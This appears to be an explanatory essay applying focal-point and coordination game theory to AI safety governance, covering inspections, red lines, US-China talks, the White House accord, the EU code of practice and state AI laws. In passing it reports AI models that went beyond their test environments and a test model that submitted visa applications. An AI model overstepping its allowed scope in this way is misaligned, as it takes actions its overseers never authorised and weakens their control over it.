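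Secrecy also weakens the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams and Nadler note that parties who deal with each other indefinitely can sustain cooperation, because each can punish a past defection by defecting later. They can only do this if they find out about the defection.

Inspection can help even when it is unreliable. Suppose that a developer in the assurance game thinks its rival is 60% likely to be holding back, which is just below the threshold at which it would hold back too. Inspectors visit the rival. They always clear a developer that is holding back, but they also clear a racing developer half the time. Before the visit, there was a 60% chance that the rival would be holding back and pass, and a 20% chance that it would be racing and pass anyway. After a clean report, the chance that it is holding back is 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is above the threshold. The rival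 needs similar evidence about the first developer, and each has to know that the other has received its evidence.

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to a lab, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Whether this access could support a slowdown depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell outsiders. If they report only to the company, they may make it safer, but its rivals will have no new reason to expect restraint.

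Some kinds of openness could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because teams that know a race is close have more reason to cut corners. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a lab is following the rule without revealing how far ahead it is.

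### Choosing one solution among several

Even when parties have a reason to cooperate, they may not agree on how. McAdams and Nadler use the example of residents along a bay who are catching too many fish. The residents could limit licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. Any of these limits may be better than overfishing, but residents may favour different ones. Residents who expect to deal with each other for years may be able to sustain one of these limits, but they still have to choose the same one, because they can't punish cheating until they agree on what counts as cheating.

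McAdams and Nadler's point applies to AI safety testing, although they do not discuss AI. Suppose two developers would both gain from a common testing standard, but each prefers its own. A common standard is worth 3 to the developer that designed it and 2 to the other, while separate standards are worth 0 to both. Each developer should then give up its own standard if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to keep theirs. A government could create that expectation by publicly naming one standard, even if it never fined anyone.

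The laboratory evidence gives some reason for caution, because players often failed to coordinate on a conspicuous option when it favoured one of them even slightly. Governments could also cancel out each other's influence by naming different standards. A shared test gives no reason to test to a developer that would rather not. It is most useful to developers that already want to cooperate but have not settled what they are promising. The lab leaders were roughly in that position in September, when they had endorsed a slower pace but had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

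### Courts without police

An agreement among American labs would still not cover developers in other countries. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. No world government exists to enforce an agreement between democracies and China, so the best precedents come from international law.

Tom Ginsburg and McAdams examined how international courts, which have no police, influence states in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (William & Mary Law Review, 2004). Ginsburg summarises their argument in *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking* (2005). States that deal with each other repeatedly develop conventions, meaning patterns of behaviour that each expects of the other. Disputes arise when a convention is vague, a new situation isn't clearly covered, or the facts are uncertain.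 If both states would rather settle than fight, a court can help by interpreting the convention, which gives them a focal point, and by making findings of fact, which give them a reason to revise their beliefs. For example, once a court has declared that a border follows a particular line, each state expects the other to defend that line, and neither gains by crossing it.

Rulings can also influence states outside the case. In a dispute between Britain and Norway, the International Court of Justice allowed Norway to measure its coastal waters from its islands, and states later wrote the rule into a 1958 treaty. But the states that negotiated the 1958 law of the sea rejected the approach of an earlier court, which had let Turkey try a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. Outside states may also use a ruling to decide which side to punish, either by damaging its reputation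 or by more direct means.

Ginsburg expects courts to have much less influence where states have no coordination problem to solve. In the 1990s, UN bodies asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. The court did not find that every use would. Ginsburg describes such requests as attempts by outsiders to impose burdens on states, and sees no obvious reason why self-interested states would comply. States might likewise have little reason to comply with a UN ruling against building more powerful AI, unless the leading states already wanted a way to stop together.

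The court's record also shows how much a legal system can achieve without reliable enforcement. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) notes that the UN Security Council has the power to enforce the court's judgments but has never used it. The paper adds that compliance is coming under growing pressure as states bring more high-profile disputes, including over Gaza and Ukraine. The theory would predict roughly this if the parties to those disputes have less shared interest in settling than the parties to a typical border case.

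### Are AI red lines clear enough?

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Whether such limits could work as focal points depends partly on whether everyone would understand them the same way. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013), in *Bringing Law to the Table*, argue that law is more likely to be focal in territorial disputes when its principles are clear and well established, and when one state has the stronger claim. AI has no obvious equivalent of a stronger claim, so a limit would have to become focal mainly through its clarity.

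The case for red lines is that a total ban is simpler than a limit. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enemies in the Second World War could settle on "no gas" more easily than on "some gas", which would have raised the question of how much and where. Amodei similarly considers a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons, the most feasible kind of agreement between rival governments.

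However, many of the proposed lines are less clear than they look. Amodei's ban would also cover companies that allow users to make biological weapons, but a model that explains ordinary microbiology may help a weapon-maker a little. The line is even harder to draw for AI that improves itself. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and there is no natural point at which such help becomes self-improvement. An official test with a published pass mark might provide a clear line, as the green poles did for road widths in McAdams's example.

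Negotiators may also prefer to be vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" in the July petition could mean current security failures to readers and the end of humanity to signatories. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was correct for a petition that needed signatures. Ginsburg notes that governments also leave treaties vague so that each can describe the text differently at home. Vague wording makes an agreement easier to sign but less useful for predicting what the other side will do.

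A clear rule can also become less clear. Yildiz and Yüksel (2024), in *The defocalizing effect of international courts*, studied how neighbouring states divide the continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts. One candidate for a focal rule was equidistance, a boundary equally far from both coasts. The International Court of Justice took different views over the years on whether this was the default. Using a dataset of states' official positions, Yildiz and Yüksel found that support for equidistance fell after key rulings and that positions became more varied. They judged other explanations unlikely to be the main cause.

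That finding poses a particular problem for AI rules, because regulators will want to revise their tests as models improve, and frequent revisions could leave developers unsure which version their rivals are following. A fixed procedure for updating the tests, announced in advance, might reduce the confusion. Red lines look most promising for specific uses such as biological weapons, and least promising for the speed of AI research, where any limit is a matter of degree.

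### What have the United States and China agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and had endorsed a broad principle about its military use. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

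An agreed channel for two governments to discuss AI incidents fits the focal-point theory well. If an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, both governments would want to avoid mistaking an accident for an act of war. Each would gain from knowing whom to call and expecting an answer, and neither would gain much by ignoring the channel, so it would need little enforcement. A government could still use it to lie.

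The military principle is harder to assess. In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new principle covers more decisions but is less clear. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list drawn up by AI is involved in some sense, and the other side can't easily observe even that. If a military believes that removing the officer would give it a decisive speed advantage, it may also be in a prisoner's dilemma.

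Neither agreement limits how fast the two countries develop AI. Amodei considers a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder to negotiate than bans on dangerous uses or shared testing before release. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War limits on missiles. A smaller loss from holding back alone does make restraint easier in the assurance game above. If the payoff from holding back alone rises from 0 to 1, the confidence each country needs that the other will also hold back falls from two thirds to one half. But the two governments would need some way to check the speed of research inside each other's labs, comparable to using satellites to count missile silos.

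## Have weakly enforced AI rules changed what developers do?

In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord that is closer to McAdams's unenforced proclamation than anything Washington and Beijing have signed. Testing whether such a rule works means comparing what companies did afterwards with what they were already doing, then asking what else could explain the change. By that test, the accord has so far produced mainly promises. A European code of practice won more signatures, but binding law backs it. The clearest sign of coordination is that New York's lawmakers rewrote their AI law to resemble California's.

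### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.)

The accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and use, watching for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and should keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

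Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the Trump AI accord set no penalties and no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord was a highly conspicuous public signal. Trump took reporters' questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway with the executives standing behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It was common knowledge who had signed. But the companies left the actual standards to later meetings, so it was less clear what the signatories could expect of one another. Each developer knew that its rivals had promised an audit, but not how demanding the audit would be.

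### Promises and completed acts

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two of the government's senior security officials run its working group on the accord. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, which agreed to the following dates, as listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

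| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **End of December 2026** | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| **End of December 2026** | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| **End of December 2026** | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
| **End of January 2027** | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| **End of January 2027** | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

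The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments all remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

By 6 December, the only completed acts under the accord were its signing, the creation of a working group and a meeting that set dates. The audits, standards and board reviews were still promises. But the dates matter to the theory because, from January, each company can check whether its rivals have hired an auditor, provided they announce it. Under the original accord, a company that put off hiring one could assume that its rivals were doing the same.

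A company that meets every deadline may not have changed its plans. OpenAI has had a board committee overseeing safety since 2024, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. If either company let in an auditor, that would therefore be weak evidence that the accord worked. It would be better evidence at a company whose leaders had made no such promise.

### Why else might the companies have signed?

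The best evidence of coordination is how the accord came about. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support among the guests. Zuckerberg described the result as something "the whole industry could come to". Companies might behave this way if each was willing to sign as long as its rivals did.

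They might also behave this way if they all wanted to calm the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks earlier, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond their test environments, so they had reputations to repair.

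Public pressure does not explain the whole pattern, because Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models and did not sign. This is also hard to reconcile with the focal-point explanation, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch and could see what the others were doing as well as anyone.

Companies may also have signed to shape or delay a binding law. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. In September such a law looked distant, since Trump was telling AI firms to police themselves and the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may have made a law seem more likely by the time the companies agreed to dates.

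Companies could also face investigation. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The commission polices deceptive business practices and has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception. A company that announced an audit and never held one might therefore face a penalty that is not in the accord. In October the task force's leaders also warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This threat is vague, but compliance that follows it could still come from ordinary deterrence.

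Finally, the accord extended an existing policy of voluntary cooperation that the companies knew well. On 2 June 2026, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

A focal effect is still possible, but each of the other explanations would predict roughly the same signatures, and no one has published evidence of what the signatories expected of their rivals before and after they signed.

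### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects including security testing, research and the labelling of AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

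The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly. Disclosure still matters for coordination, because rivals cannot base their expectations on precautions they don't know about. The study also doesn't compare the companies' disclosures with what they would have disclosed without the commitments, so a company with a high score may have been planning to take the same steps anyway.

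A promise made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is better evidence of a change. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The original sixteen had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so nine had adopted one since the promise. Several, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit.

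General public concern had no February deadline, so it does not easily explain that timing. The promise probably affected when companies published, and perhaps whether some published at all. The timing does not show that they built their models differently, or that they acted because they expected their rivals to. Each may have just wanted to avoid embarrassment in Paris. Eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's count.

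Publishing a policy is also easier than following it. Google had promised in Seoul to be open about how it tests its models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The promise was worded loosely enough to allow that argument, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

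### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and have a copyright policy. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

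OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but under its timetable the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Compliance with the code in its first year is not evidence of what a rule can do without penalties, because companies could foresee the fines and were designing models that they would still be selling when the fines began.

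xAI provides the most suggestive change in behaviour. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at rival labs criticised it publicly. In August, weeks after signing the safety chapter, it published a report on the model and a finished version of its risk policy, which it had left in draft since February. The code may have prompted this, but so may the criticism or the start of the Act's duties.

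Meta is the obvious non-signatory to check for convergence with the code. Its risk policy overlaps with the code, but Meta published it five months before the code came out. Because Meta must obey the Act whether or not it signs, any later resemblance between its practices and the code could come from the Act.

The code appeals to companies mainly because the Commission offered signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, which a company would want even if no rival signed. This is closer to McAdams's point about clarifying a vague rule than to a Hawk-Dove game. Coordination may still matter later, if signing becomes so common that regulators and customers expect it of everyone. OpenAI was already treating the code as a reference point in August 2025, when it urged California's governor to count companies that had signed it as complying with the state's rules.

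### New York follows California

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, the first American state law aimed at the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and she presented the result as building on California's law.

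| | California's SB 53 | New York's bill as passed | New York's law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developers covered** | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Usual deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
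| **Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm** | No | Yes | No |

California cannot punish New York's legislators, and they had no duty to obey it, so the usual explanations for compliance, penalties and legitimacy, don't apply. The two states were plausibly in a mixed-motive game, in which each might prefer its own rules but both could gain from matching ones. Matching rules are cheaper for companies to follow and harder for opponents to dismiss as a patchwork. California acted first, which gave New York a text to match.

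Lobbying is the main rival explanation. AI companies and investors had opposed the New York bill, and apart from the reporting deadline, which stayed stricter than California's, the changes in the table all weakened it. Eight days before Hochul announced the deal, Trump had also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This pressure can explain why New York weakened its bill, but it explains less well why New York chose California's revenue threshold and much of California's wording over other ways of weakening the bill. A focal point seems most likely to have mattered in that choice.

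The effect on developers is harder to see. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law is due to follow in January 2027. The leading companies had published safety policies before either law existed, so California mostly made an existing practice mandatory, though breaking a published framework can now lead to a fine. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

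### What did the rules tell companies?

Under McAdams's information theory, a rule can also work by revealing what officials and the public think. Companies learned little about the public from the White House accord, because polls had already shown public opinion and an executive of one of the companies had written the draft. They also learned little about the risks, which they knew from their own incidents.

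It was more informative about official attitudes, but mostly reassuring. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that had been preparing for strict rules could reasonably have relaxed. The task force's warning in October was less reassuring, at least on reporting incidents. So if the signatories do more than they had planned, information about official attitudes probably explains less of the change than it would for a law passed over the industry's objections.

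Companies learned from the European code what the regulator would accept, which they badly needed to know. This probably explains more of the code's success than any change in what companies expected of one another. California's governor had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, so his signing of SB 53 showed roughly how much regulation a state that depends on the technology industry would accept. New York may have learned from California's decision as well as coordinating on it. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that the second state will copy the first.

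### Can an early rule be worse than none?

The accord resembles a term sheet, the short list of main points that businesses agree on before lawyers write the contract. Under McAdams's theory, a bad term sheet can become a focal point as easily as a good one. Companies would build their safety teams around it, investors and customers would come to expect it, and legislators would find it the easiest text to turn into law.

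One worry about this accord is that Zuckerberg drafted it as the American alternative after his company had refused the European code. It is as if one of the drivers at McAdams's intersection had told the bystander which car to wave through. The accord also relies on outside auditors without settling who is qualified. An auditor of technology companies makes this complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. If a cheap audit counts as much as a thorough one, the companies may all settle on the cheap one.

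An example with invented numbers illustrates how such a rule could last. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both use a strong audit standard, 2 if both use a weak one, and 0 if their standards differ. If both start with the weak standard, each should switch once it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to switch. If switching also reduces each developer's payoff by 0.5, because it has already built its systems around the weak standard, the threshold rises to 50%. Both would still be better off with the strong standard, but switching becomes harder the longer they wait.

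The best defense of an early, vague rule is that without one, each company would have decided for itself, and that habit can also become difficult to change. A vague accord at least establishes that outsiders should check a developer's work, and governments can add detail later, much as the airport in McAdams's example enlarged its no-smoking section in stages. The accord had no dates in September but had five commitments with dates by early December. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", although David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a sign that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety.

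This reply is convincing if the companies would gain from a stronger standard and need only a signal to move together. It is much less convincing if they prefer the weak standard and the public bears the risk, because a new announcement would then give them no reason to switch, and improving the rule would require a penalty. Either way, a proper audit will be easiest to define before the first auditors finish their work.
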